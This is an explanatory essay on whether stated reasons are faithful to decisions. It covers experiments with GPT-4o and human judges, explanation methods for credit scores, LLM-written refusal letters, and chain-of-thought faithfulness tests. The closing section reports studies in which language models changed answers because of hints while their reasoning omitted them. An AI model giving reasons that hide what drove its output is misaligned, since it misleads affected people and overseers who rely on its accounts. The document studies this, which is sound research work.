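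GPT-4o's rationales fit its behaviour better than the judges' reasons fit theirs. The model cited precedent and was influenced by it, and it neither mentioned the defendant's character nor was influenced by it much. None of its rationales contradicted its ruling. But even when the precedent favoured reversing the conviction, GPT-4o still affirmed it about 76% of the time. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards affirming, perhaps because most appeals fail and the model's training text reflects that. If so, something other than the cited precedent produced many of those rulings.

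Posner and Saran's attempts to make GPT-4o rule more like a judge give further reason for caution. When they told it to consider sympathy, it acknowledged Horvat's later work for reconciliation in its rationales but dismissed it as no excuse. Under this instruction, the precedent no longer affected its decisions, yet it still cited precedent in 89% of its rationales. When they told it to decide Horvat's case as a legal realist, with the precedent favouring affirmance, it affirmed every time, as it had before, but its rationales changed from legal arguments to moral and policy arguments.

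Posner and Saran also asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's decision in the role of a legal scholar. This time its answers varied with the defendant but its rationales didn't mention him, the same fault the judges had shown. Posner and Saran say this made the model more like a human judge, but as they describe the result, it agreed more often with the conviction of the *sympathetic* man.

The comparison with people has limits. Running one model a hundred times is more like asking one person a hundred times than asking a hundred people. When Posner and Saran repeated the runs with the same settings, 24 of the 100 rulings changed. GPT-4o couldn't take in all the documents at once, so it worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries may have left out details bearing on sympathy. But they also report that those details were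 in the agreed facts and the briefs, which the model received in full.

They then ran fourteen further tests with other models and settings. In twelve, the model's rulings were closer to the students' than to the judges'. GPT-4.1 accounted for both exceptions, and at one setting it tended to rule against precedent. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant, while Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the unsympathetic one at one setting and neither at another. Gemini 3 Pro followed precedent and ignored sympathy, but although it was closer to the students than to the judges, its rates of affirming still differed from the students' by an average of 33 points. So a buyer can't assume that a language model will ignore sympathy just because GPT-4o mostly did.

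### Whether a formalist judges better

In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He and Saran argue that GPT-4o is probably a worse judge than the professionals, who know when a rule would produce a bad result, because it ruled like the students. They think the model learned its formalism from an "official story" judges tell about themselves, that they apply the law and do not make it. Judges repeat this story in their published opinions and leave out much of what influenced them.

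Posner and Saran's argument from the students is weaker than they suggest. Students may lack many skills that a judge needs and still be better at ignoring a defendant's personality. It is also unclear whether the experienced judges were using wisdom when they favoured Horvat, since none of them defended doing so.

For anyone who has to evaluate an explanation, though, the dispute about good judging matters less than it seems. A realist judge may well be right to depart from precedent to avoid an injustice, but if her opinion cites only precedent, the losing side can't challenge her view of what was just. Posner and Saran see the same problem in a machine built to imitate judges fully, because it would have to decide like a realist and explain its decisions like a formalist. They doubt that any democracy would accept that.

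### A car accident

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a more ordinary case and found no evidence that sympathy affected their rulings. This result is the best evidence against generalising from the war-crimes appeal.

Beatrice Parker was severely injured in a car that her friend Gary Rodgers was driving. A court had put her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska did not, so the judges had to decide which state's law applied. Klerman and Spamann varied three things:

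- the court: judges in Wyoming had to apply the law of the place where the accident happened, while judges in South Dakota had to choose whichever state had the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the materials suggested was the one where both friends had lived;
- the place: the accident happened in one of the two states, and the friends lived in the other;
- the people: either Parker or Rodgers was the more sympathetic, through details such as working as a paramedic or dealing drugs.

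Lawyers call Wyoming's test a rule and South Dakota's a standard, which leaves more to the judge. Overall, Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the rulings. Posner and Saran (2026) report in *Silicon Formalism* that the judges followed the law 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The judges followed it more often under the rule (10 of 13 cases) than under the standard (22 of 48).

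Something other than sympathy may have influenced the judges. The materials described Parker's injuries in gruesome detail, and a judge who thought it unjust to cap her damages could avoid doing so by choosing Nebraska law. Only 31% of the judges applied the cap, although the law required it in 46% of their cases. Klerman and Spamann's own summary, published in the blog post *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Lutzi, 2023), also mentions some bias towards plaintiffs. But the sample is too small to establish that judges were avoiding the cap.

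If the cap influenced the judges, most of their opinions did not show it. In South Dakota, 17 judges chose Nebraska law when the standard pointed to Kansas, and none of them mentioned the cap. Nine of the 17 wrote that the two friends lived in different states. That was true only because Rodgers had moved after the accident, and the legal test depends on where people lived when it happened.

This could have been a convenient excuse or an honest mistake. Nine other South Dakota judges wrongly chose Kansas law, which cost Parker $500,000, and five of them made the same mistake about where the friends lived. A judge looking for an excuse to help her would not have made it in a ruling that hurt her, so at least some of the mistakes were probably honest. Two Wyoming judges were more open. They refused to apply the cap and cited a public policy exception, which was probably close to their real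 reason.

Posner and Saran also ran the case on GPT-5, which followed the law in all 200 runs and wrote clear and accurate opinions. Gemini 3 Pro also followed it every time. Older models did worse. GPT-4.1 followed the law only 50% of the time, because it always applied the law of the state where the friends had lived, even when Wyoming's rule required otherwise. GPT-4o followed the law 90% of the time. When it didn't, its opinions were franker than the judges', and 7 of its 21 wrong rulings for Nebraska mentioned that Nebraska had no cap.

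Scoring the decisions this way assumes that South Dakota's standard has one right answer, and Posner and Saran aren't sure that it does. One judge chose Kansas because the car rental, accident and medical treatment all took place there, and dismissed the friends' shared home state as comparatively trivial. That looks more like a reasonable use of discretion than an error. Some of the gap between the judges and GPT-5 may therefore reflect different readings of how much discretion the standard allows.

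### Which influences recur

Researchers have found a sympathy effect often enough that the war-crimes result is unlikely to be a fluke. In one experiment in *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015), judges had to decide whether a man who pasted a fake visa into a genuine passport had forged an identification document. Some read that he had entered the country to find someone who had stolen from a drug cartel, and others that he wanted to earn money for his nine-year-old daughter's liver transplant. His motive had nothing to do with the definition of forgery, but judges interpreted the law more favourably for the father.

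Katz describes a 2019 experiment by John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li in which Chinese judges awarded a tenant more compensation for a delayed move if the landlord had poor character. The judges justified their awards by interpreting vague standards, legal concepts and even the facts to support them. Such opinions are hard to fault because a fair judge could also have adopted each interpretation.

Katz's own study compares legal practitioners' decisions with their written reasons. He asked 339 practitioners to interpret ambiguous rules. In one case, they decided whether someone who left containers of drinking water in the open was littering. The water was for hikers in one version and for drug smugglers in the other. Sympathy affected the answers in two of his four cases, including among people whose written reasoning didn't mention the detail he had changed. It had less effect on people told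 to follow the plain meaning of the text than on those told to consider the drafter's intention or good policy.

Not every irrelevant detail has this effect. In a 2016 study by Dan Kahan and colleagues, which Katz also cites, laypeople and law students interpreted ambiguous rules in favour of people who shared their politics, but judges and lawyers didn't. Legal training or experience may protect against some biases but not others.

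Spamann and colleagues (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, gave an international criminal appeal to 299 judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. Besides the precedent and the defendant, they varied a sentence anchor, a short, medium or long prison term that might influence the judge's sentence. The precedent had a barely detectable effect, which the researchers estimated was smaller than the effects of the defendant's character and the anchor. The study had nearly ten times as many judges as the 2016 experiment, so it is much better evidence that a persuasive precedent has little influence on rulings in such a case. The judges' written reasons differed from country to country, but not between common-law countries, where precedent is central, and civil-law countries, which rely more on codes.

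### Evidence from real courts

Judges in an experiment know that nobody will go to prison because of their ruling. Studies of real courts avoid this problem, but researchers can rarely control what each judge sees.

*A Randomized Field Experiment on Wikipedia's Influence on Judges' Legal Reasoning* (2022) describes an experiment in which law students wrote Wikipedia articles about decided cases. The articles led judges to cite those cases more often and influenced the wording of their opinions. A judge may therefore cite a precedent partly because she or someone on her staff read an anonymous article about it, though the study doesn't show that Wikipedia changed who won.

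Bail decisions suggest a different mismatch, between the law's expectation that judges weigh all the relevant facts about a defendant and how judges actually decide. *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (Dhami, 2003) compared two models of judges' decisions in two courts, one that weighs many facts, as due process requires, and one that follows a simple rule of thumb. The simple rule predicted the decisions better. In effect, the judges were "passing the buck" by following what the police, the prosecution or the previous bench had already decided. Those earlier decisions had no significant relation to the characteristics of the case.

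A judge who follows the prosecution but writes that she considered all the circumstances has given an unfaithful reason. But a rule can predict a judge's decisions without being how she made them, since a careful judge who agreed with the prosecution for her own reasons would leave much the same record. *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions* (Leiser and Schatzberg, 2008) also failed to reproduce Dhami's result when comparing similar models on 639 traffic-court files. Its judges were sentencing offenders rather than deciding on bail, so both findings could be right.

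### The hungry judges

The most famous study of judges is also one of the least reliable. In 2011, Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso published an analysis of 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges on prisoners' requests for early release. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session. The rate fell almost to zero by the next food break, then returned to about 65% after it. Danziger and colleagues attributed the decline to mental fatigue, and the finding became known as the "hungry judge" effect.

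If the finding were right, it would be an extreme case of unfaithful reasons, because no judge would write that she refused to release a prisoner because it was nearly lunchtime. But Chatziathanasiou's *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (2022) sets out several objections that together make the finding very doubtful.

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed court staff and learned that the order of cases was related to their merits, contrary to what the study had assumed. The judges tried to finish all the cases from one prison before each break, and usually heard prisoners without lawyers last, who are less likely to succeed at any hour. Lawyers with several clients could also choose the order, and may have put their strongest cases first. Danziger and colleagues replied that their result held after accounting for legal representation, but they didn't report whether the effect shrank.

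Andreas Glöckner showed that ordinary planning could produce a similar pattern, because granting a request took longer than refusing one. If a grant takes eight minutes and a refusal five, a judge with six minutes left before lunch has time only for a refusal. If she can guess a case's length from the thickness of the file, she will start one heading for refusal and leave a likely grant until after the break. Glöckner simulated a judge who never tired hearing 10,000 cases, and the rate of favourable rulings still fell sharply towards the end of each session. He also found that the original analysis had exaggerated the fall by leaving out the last 5% of cases.

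The psychologist Daniel Lakens argued that the effect was too large for hunger to explain. If hunger affected people's minds that much, he wrote, society would "fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45".

Hunger may still affect judges, but Chatziathanasiou is right that the study can't support how people use it in debates about AI. Critics of risk scores such as COMPAS point out that the software may be biased and that its workings are secret. Defenders often answer that judges are no better, and cite the study. This makes almost any software look like an improvement, so it distorts the comparison of the software's risks and benefits. Chatziathanasiou also warns that describing courts as worse than they are can needlessly damage public trust in them.

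He doesn't deny that judges are biased, and his arguments don't affect the experiments on sympathy, which randomly assigned participants to see different defendants. Anyone arguing that human reasons are often unfaithful should cite those experiments instead, along with Klerman and Spamann's failure to find the effect.

### Whether writing reasons changes the decision

One argument for requiring reasons is that people who must write them decide more carefully. Katz and Zamir add that the requirement should also keep judges closer to the law.

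Some experimental evidence supports this. Katz lists ways to reduce judges' biases, including taking time to deliberate, signing a promise to be impartial, and writing down the decision, which he credits to a 2018 study by Liu. But writing doesn't remove the influence of sympathy. The judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment had to write reasons, and the defendant still made a large difference to their rulings. The practitioners in Katz's study also wrote reasons. Because everyone in these experiments had to write, the results can't show whether the bias would have been worse without that requirement.

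Testing whether having to give reasons changes decisions requires comparing people who must give them with people who need not. Posner and Saran made a similar comparison with GPT-4o. In some runs of the war-crimes appeal, they asked it for a ruling without a rationale. The results differed slightly but showed the same pattern, so having to write a rationale made little difference to how that model ruled.

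Katz and Zamir designed four experiments around what they call hard cases, where following the formal rule would be unfair to someone. They tested whether giving reasons, which earlier research had studied as a way to reduce bias, also makes people less willing to depart from the rule. They also tested the influence of earlier rulings, for instance whether others are more likely to bend a rule in an easy case after a court has bent it in a hard one.

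In a hard case, a more careful decision may not come with a more faithful explanation. A judge who wants to spare a widow from a harsh deadline might decide, once she has to write an opinion, that she can't defend doing so, and enforce the deadline. The duty to give reasons would then have changed her decision, and her reasons would be faithful. Another judge might spare the widow anyway and write that the deadline was ambiguous, in which case the duty would have changed only her written opinion.

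## Producing an explanation of a score or a rule-based refusal

A bank can change one fact in an applicant's file and run its scoring model on the case again, which nobody can do with a judge. It can find out in seconds whether a refused applicant would have passed with a different postcode. But the model only produces a number, so someone still has to turn that number into reasons. The bank can make this easier by choosing a model simple enough to read, or it can use a complex model and explain its scores post hoc with a separate method.

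Even when the whole model can be written on one line, the main reason for a refusal can depend on who the bank compares the applicant with. A reason can also be true but useless as advice.

### The case for models people can read

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a system turns its inputs into its output. A points table that a clerk can add up by hand is highly interpretable, while a model that sums the outputs of hundreds of decision trees is hard to interpret, although each tree is simple.

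Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the best-known case for using only readable models when the stakes are high. She argued that an explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would be a copy of it, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one person in ten.

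A bank can partly answer this by running both models on each applicant and seeing where they differ. Rudin's point that two models can make the same predictions from different facts is harder to answer. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that imitated COMPAS, the risk score in the Loomis case. The imitation used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replied that COMPAS may not depend on race at all, except through its correlation with age and criminal record.

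She also called it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data made up of meaningful facts such as age or income. Her main exhibit was a model that an algorithm had built from Florida court data. It predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if any of these is true:

- he is a man aged 18 to 20;
- the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences;
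- the defendant has more than three earlier offences.

This list made about as many mistakes of each kind as COMPAS on the data from Broward County, but COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of those, more than half the forms will contain an error. Anyone can also see what the list leaves out, such as how serious the current offence is. According to Rudin, COMPAS leaves that out as well, and many judges may not know it. A readable model isn't necessarily fair, but people can argue about it because they can see what it counts. This list, for example, counts being a young man against a defendant, which a court might find unacceptable.

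Rudin proposed banning complex models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. As a milder alternative, she suggested requiring organisations that introduce a complex model to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. She admitted that readable models take more skill and computing time to build, and that companies make money from secret models.

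### What a readable model costs in accuracy

Whether such a ban would do much harm depends on how much worse readable models perform. Researchers usually compare credit models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

Older evidence favoured complex models. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods on several credit datasets, in which models that combine many simpler ones gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC. But interpretable models have improved since. One of the strongest is the explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each fact about an applicant, such as income, and adds up the results. A lender can print and check the curves.

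Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, tried it on loans from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lender. It reached an AUC of 0.674, against 0.669 for XGBoost, a popular method that sums many decision trees, and 0.665 for logistic regression, the banks' traditional method. Ten of the 86 features were enough to get nearly the same result. They chose those ten by training a complex model and seeing which features it relied on, so a complex model can help to build a readable one even if it is never used to decide a case. But they didn't tune XGBoost extensively, and none of the models predicted default very well.

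Other recent comparisons also found that interpretable models perform about as well as their competitors. In *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026), a logistic regression adapted to use daily records of customers' behaviour scored 0.900 and XGBoost scored 0.894, a difference that could be due to chance. In medicine, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports that an explainable boosting machine that screened for heart disease scored 0.843 and its best competitor scored 0.844. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) reports that even scores people can add up by hand often lose very little performance.

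The exceptions can be large, though. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven datasets using F1, another measure on which 1 is perfect. Logistic regression scored 0.70 and XGBoost 0.72 on one dataset, but they scored 0.48 and 0.94 on another, where a decision tree, which is also readable, scored 0.84. Less readable models are also improving. *TabArena* (2025) found that newer neural networks match or beat models like XGBoost on many tables of data.

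A lender can't tell beforehand which readable method will suit its data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 such methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, it found no stable ranking, and a dataset's characteristics didn't reliably predict which method would do best. It therefore makes sense to try several. Rudin's claim holds up fairly well for credit, where the facts are few and meaningful, but it only describes what usually happens. A bank that says it needs a complex model should be able to show how much less accurate the readable ones were.

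### One refusal with two main reasons

Suppose a bank takes Rudin's advice and approves anyone whose score z is above 0, where

z = 0.6 + 0.8 × income − 1.2 × card use − 0.9 × missed payments + 0.5 × history

Card use is the share of their credit limit that an applicant has borrowed, and history is how long they have had credit. All four are in standardised units, so 0 is the average applicant and 1 is one standard deviation above average. A woman applies with values of −0.5, 0.8, 1.0 and −1.0. Her score is 0.6 − 0.40 − 0.96 − 0.90 − 0.50 = −2.16, and the bank refuses her.

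Nothing about this model is hidden, but "What was the main reason?" has two correct answers, depending on whom the bank compares her with. To say how much each factor hurt her, the bank has to multiply the factor's weight by the difference between her value and that person's. The table compares her with the average applicant, whose values are all 0, and with the average approved applicant, whose values are 0.3, −0.3, −0.5 and 0.2.

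| Factor | Her value | Effect compared with the average applicant | Effect compared with approved applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.5 | −0.40 | −0.64 |
| Card use | 0.8 | **−0.96** | −1.32 |
| Missed payments | 1.0 | −0.90 | **−1.35** |
| Length of history | −1.0 | −0.50 | −0.60 |
| Total | | −2.76 | −3.91 |

She was refused mainly for her card use when compared with all applicants, but mainly for missed payments when compared with approved applicants, because they miss unusually few. Each column adds up exactly to the gap between her score and that of the person she is compared with (0.6 for the average applicant and 1.75 for the approved one).

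American credit rules allow both comparisons. The choice between them matters little here, since a letter that named both factors would be accurate under either, but it would matter more if the bank named only one factor.

The numbers in the table are Shapley values, which come from a method in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The popular software for calculating them is called SHAP. Start with the reference person's file and replace her values with the applicant's, one factor at a time, noting how much the score moves at each step. Then do the same in every possible order and average the results for each factor. As a formula, the value for factor j is

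φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of factors and the sum runs over every group S of the other factors. Here |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the score when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference person's. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the group S comes before j.

In the bank's model, the order makes no difference because each factor adds its own amount whatever the others are. If the bank also subtracted 0.6 from anyone with both high card use and missed payments, whichever of the two came second would seem to lower her score by that extra amount. Averaging over the orders would assign 0.3 to each, so compared with an average applicant, card use would become −1.26 and missed payments −1.20. The split is fair, but the model gives no basis for saying that each factor caused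 half of the penalty.

Four factors give 16 combinations to score, but 86 give far too many, so SHAP uses shortcuts. Mixing two people's files can also produce an impossible borrower, such as one who owes nothing but has used half her limit. Schwartz and colleagues warn that if two factors are closely related, SHAP may divide the credit between them or even give them opposite signs.

### How much the comparison matters

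The example was built to make the main reason change, but this also happens in more realistic models. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant with people who had only just passed, once using 50 picked at random and once using the 50 whose records the model treated as most like the applicant's. The main reason differed between the two comparisons for 32% of refusals.

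Because they had written the simulation, they knew every applicant's true risk and could check how much the model's errors mattered. Replacing the model with the true risks changed the leading reason for only about 7%. The choice of comparison therefore caused much more disagreement than the model's errors did.

Sudjianto and Burakov picked one applicant because her case was extreme. She had an account at least 90 days overdue and had borrowed 53% of her credit limit. The randomly chosen people had also borrowed 53% on average, but only about half of them had any late payments. When she was compared with them, her late payments explained the whole gap and her borrowing explained none of it. The similar people had all paid late at some point, but had borrowed only 27% of their limits. When she was compared with them, her borrowing was the main reason for the gap. Sudjianto and Burakov don't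 say which comparison is right, and someone has to choose one before their mathematics can be used to divide up the gap.

The choice of comparison should depend on what the applicant wants to know. Comparing her with the average applicant shows what is unusual about her file, while comparing her with the average person who passed shows what separates her from approval. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe the reasons in American credit notices as an attempt to show where the applicant is most deficient relative to such an average. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) lists further options, including someone with nearly the best possible values and someone who barely passes. A bank that can choose among these after seeing the results could pick whichever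 gives the least awkward reason, so it would be safer to make it pick one in advance and name it in the letter.

### What she would have to change

To learn how to get the loan, the applicant needs a counterfactual explanation, which none of these figures provides. Her score must rise by more than 2.16, and each one-unit drop in card use raises it by 1.2. If she changed only her card use, it would have to fall by slightly more than 2.16 ÷ 1.2 = 1.8 units, from 0.8 to just below −1.0, where her score would be 0. If the average applicant uses 40% of their card limit and one unit is 25 percentage points, she would have to cut her borrowing from 60% of her limit to just under 15%.

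Missed payments would have to fall by 2.4 units, to −1.4. Suppose that zero missed payments, the lowest possible number, is −0.6 on the standardised scale. Reaching zero would raise her score by only 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44, to −0.72, and the bank would still refuse her. So she could never reverse the refusal by changing her missed payments alone, even though they are the main reason for it when the bank compares her with approved applicants.

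She could combine the two. With no missed payments on her record, she would only need to reduce her card use to just below 0.2, or 45% of her limit. That might be easier or harder for her, since old missed payments only drop off a record with time. There are many other combinations, and the bank doesn't know which would be easiest for her. Rudin raises this objection to counterfactuals in general, arguing that the smallest change in the model's units may not be the easiest for the person to make.

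The arithmetic also holds only if she can change one factor without affecting the others and the bank keeps the same model. If she closed a card to reduce her borrowing, she might shorten her credit history or lower her limit.

### Asking the model about similar people

A complex model has no list of weights to read. LIME, another popular method, builds a simple model that imitates it around a single applicant:

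1. It makes many slightly altered copies of her file.
2. It asks the complex model to score each one.
3. It fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to those scores, counting the copies most like her file the most.
4. It reports the weights of the simple model as the explanation.

Górski calls the simple model a surrogate because it stands in for the complex one. If the effect of an input in the complex model changes sharply across its range, the weights will depend on how much the copies differ from the original. For example, a model might penalise card use only above 80% of the limit. For an applicant at 60%, the surrogate would give card use weight only if the copies varied widely enough for some to exceed 80%.

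Even when LIME works perfectly, it can give a different main reason from SHAP, and both can be correct because they measure different things. LIME measures how steeply the score changes with each factor. Applied to the bank's one-line score, it would recover the weights, of which card use has the largest at −1.2. SHAP measures how much each factor contributes to a particular gap, in this case between the applicant and approved people, and would put missed payments first.

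Researchers therefore want to test which explanation is more faithful, but the tests also give conflicting results. One common test, sufficiency, keeps only the facts the explanation cites and checks whether the model gives the same result. Another, comprehensiveness, removes those facts and checks whether the result changes. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy and also anyone without an income, and an applicant has both problems. An explanation that cites only the bankruptcy passes the first test, because the bankruptcy is enough to refuse him, but fails the second, because the bank would still refuse him without it.

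Shanklin, Němeček and Biega proved in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) that these two tests, and a third that checks whether an explanation correctly predicts changes in the score, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They still consider faithfulness meaningful, but "accurately represents the model" leaves open what an explanation should say about the model, and they argue that its use should decide that. They examined an American bank's proposed method for choosing the reasons in its refusal letters, and found that the rules and purpose of such letters supported some of the method's choices and left others open. A lender that reports a high faithfulness score should therefore say which test it used and why that test suits a refusal letter.

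### Lawyers read the highlighted passages

When the input is a document, explanation methods often highlight the words that mattered. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, checked whether lawyers would accept such highlights as reasons. They trained a model to predict from case documents whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. It performed moderately well, with an F1 of 0.77. They then used two methods to extract passages from ten cases. MaRC hides as much of the text as it can while preserving the model's prediction. ISR tries several ways of scoring words, including LIME, and picks whichever finds the passages that affect the prediction most.

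One lawyer marked the passages they thought supported a violation. A second lawyer read each of the three sets of passages, without the rest of the case, and judged whether it supported a violation and whether it was enough to conclude that there was one. ISR's passages failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven. Many were scraps such as "stated that, based" or parts of dates. The first lawyer's selections were fewer and longer, often whole paragraphs that set out the events in order.

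MaRC nevertheless did well on the automated tests of faithfulness, scoring 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, against 0.25 and 0.45 for words picked at random. So the passages it highlighted affected the model's output even though they made no sense to a lawyer. ISR's results were mixed. It scored 0.28 for sufficiency and 0.62 for comprehensiveness, but ranked above MaRC in a further test that retrained the model without the highlighted words.

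The methods may have cut sensible reasons into useless pieces, which the study's settings would have encouraged by allowing ISR passages as short as five word fragments. Or the model may have relied on dates and stray phrases that happen to go with violations. In that case, the lawyer's complaint is about the model, and a more readable explanation would only have hidden the problem. We can't tell from the study which happened, and ten cases judged by one expert are too few for precise rates. But the study does show that a good faithfulness score doesn't make an explanation usable, and that experts shouldn't reject an explanation as unfaithful just because it looks absurd.

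### A true reason that doesn't help

Many refusals come from written rules rather than a score, and organisations increasingly ask a language model to explain the refusal. The model only explains a decision already determined by the rules, so researchers can check its explanation against them exactly. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, did this for seven sets of rules, including those for American food assistance, public housing and student aid.

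In one case, a family applied for public housing under rules that bar anyone with net assets above $100,000 and anyone who owns a suitable home. The family failed on both grounds. Given the rules and the application, Gemma-4-12B, a small language model from Google, generated an explanation that correctly said the family's assets were over the limit and cited the right regulation, but left out the home. If the family brought its assets below the limit and reapplied, the agency would still refuse it because of the home.

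Arunkumar says an explanation gives recourse if changing only the facts it cites could reverse the decision on the same request, so telling a student to apply for another grant doesn't count. He also shows how to predict from the rules alone when an explanation will fail to give recourse. A reason here is a minimal set of facts that is enough by itself to cause the refusal. An explanation gives recourse only if it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason, so citing one reason is enough only when that reason shares a changeable fact with each of the others.

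The housing family's two reasons, assets and home ownership, have no fact in common, so neither alone gives recourse. In one of the seven rule sets, which controls access to software projects, every reason involved the person's role, so giving her the right role removed them all. In the other six, at least 95% of the refusals with several reasons had no single reason that gave recourse. A letter that cites only the loan applicant's card use passes the same test if she can get her borrowing low enough, but one that cites only her missed payments fails.

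Arunkumar drew 420 hypothetical cases from the seven rule sets, half of them with several reasons for refusal. All 20 language models he tested wrote explanations for that harder half, and the table shows how often those explanations gave recourse.

| Models | Explanations that gave recourse |
|---|---|
| 11 small open models | 23% to 70% |
| 4 larger open models | 44% to 97% |
| 5 commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI | 92% to 99% |

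The strongest models still had trouble when reasons piled up. With four or more independent reasons, the commercial models' average fell to 84%.

Checking the explanations for correctness did not identify the bad ones. In the harder cases, an explanation that cited a genuine reason was no more likely to give recourse than one that didn't (AUC 0.49, about chance). Language models asked to judge the explanations made the same mistake, rating 84% to 89% of them as correct or nearly so. But when Arunkumar asked the models whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved, the best judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, separated good explanations from bad ones almost perfectly (AUC 0.97). A reviewer checking whether a refusal letter is useful should ask the same question.

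These percentages are generous because they count an explanation as successful if any change to the cited facts would work, even one the explanation never suggests. In a separate test, three of the small models generated advice on exactly what to change, and following it worked only 17% to 21% of the time. The cases were also computer-generated combinations of facts, so they don't show how often real applicants have several grounds against them. In about half to six-sevenths of the benefit refusals with several reasons, no advice could have helped, because facts the applicant couldn't change, such as citizenship or a past conviction, were enough to disqualify her. The study didn't test whether the models would tell her this.

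### What made the advice better

Asking a model to tell the person what would need to change made almost no difference. A one-sentence instruction to name every rule that caused the refusal raised the success rate of each of the 14 open models that had room to improve, by between 14 and 61 percentage points, but their explanations became longer and most of the small models cited more irrelevant facts. Letting models reason at length before answering also helped, raising the success rates of four open models from 40–77% to 89–99%.

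The models also needed to see the rules. Gemma-4-31B, the best open model, fell from 97% to 58% when it had only the application and the decision. Its position was then much like that of a loan officer who has a file and a score and must guess how the two are connected.

The most dependable method was to have a program work out every reason directly from the rules and have the language model only put those reasons into sentences. Three of the weaker models did this successfully 95% of the time on average. Arunkumar recommends building explanations this way, which seems right wherever the agency has its rules in a form a computer can run.

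Listing every reason conflicts with the American guidance that credit applicants rarely benefit from more than four. An applicant refused on five independent grounds could be told four of them, fix those, and be refused again for the fifth. If a letter has to be short, the lender should at least disclose that other grounds remain.

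## Testing whether a language model's stated reasons drove its decision

When a language model explains a refusal that followed from written rules, researchers can check the explanation against those rules. They can't do that if the model made the decision itself, as when a bank gives it a loan applicant's whole file and has it both decide and write the refusal letter.

However, researchers can change one detail in the file and run the language model again, as they can with a scoring model. The language model keeps no memory of the earlier version of the file. Researchers can also record its internal activity while it works.

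Many models write out their working before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and they mostly test it rather than the final answer. An applicant would normally see only the answer.

### Adding a cue

The most common test resembles the stocking experiment, except that researchers can see which individual answers changed:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
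2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours it.
3. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

If it doesn't, the reasoning has left out something that changed the answer.

Turpin and colleagues popularized the test with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they showed models worked examples whose correct answers were all in the same position. The models then tended to pick that position but gave other reasons in their explanations.

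Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Claude's rate was 44% lower on the harder of two question sets than on the easier one, and R1's was 32% lower. The drop is discouraging for legal uses, since people mostly contest the hard cases.

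Newer models have done better, though different graders scored them. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The share of those runs in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and a model's developer and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged the hint 54% of the time when it was someone else's opinion, but only 36% of the time when it was a claim that they had already given a certain answer.

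Young also searched for words that referred to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A keyword search is crude, but the gap is large. A refused applicant would see only the final answer, so a bank that wanted to know what had influenced its model should keep the reasoning as well as the letter it sends.

### What counts as mentioning it

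These percentages depend heavily on the grader. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) had three graders judge the same 10,276 cases. The table shows how often each grader found that the model had acknowledged the hint.

| Grader | All cases | DeepSeek-R1 only | Hints giving someone's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 74.4% | 91.6% | 96.8% |
| Keyword search, then a panel of three models | 82.6% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
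| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% | 74.8% | 53.9% |

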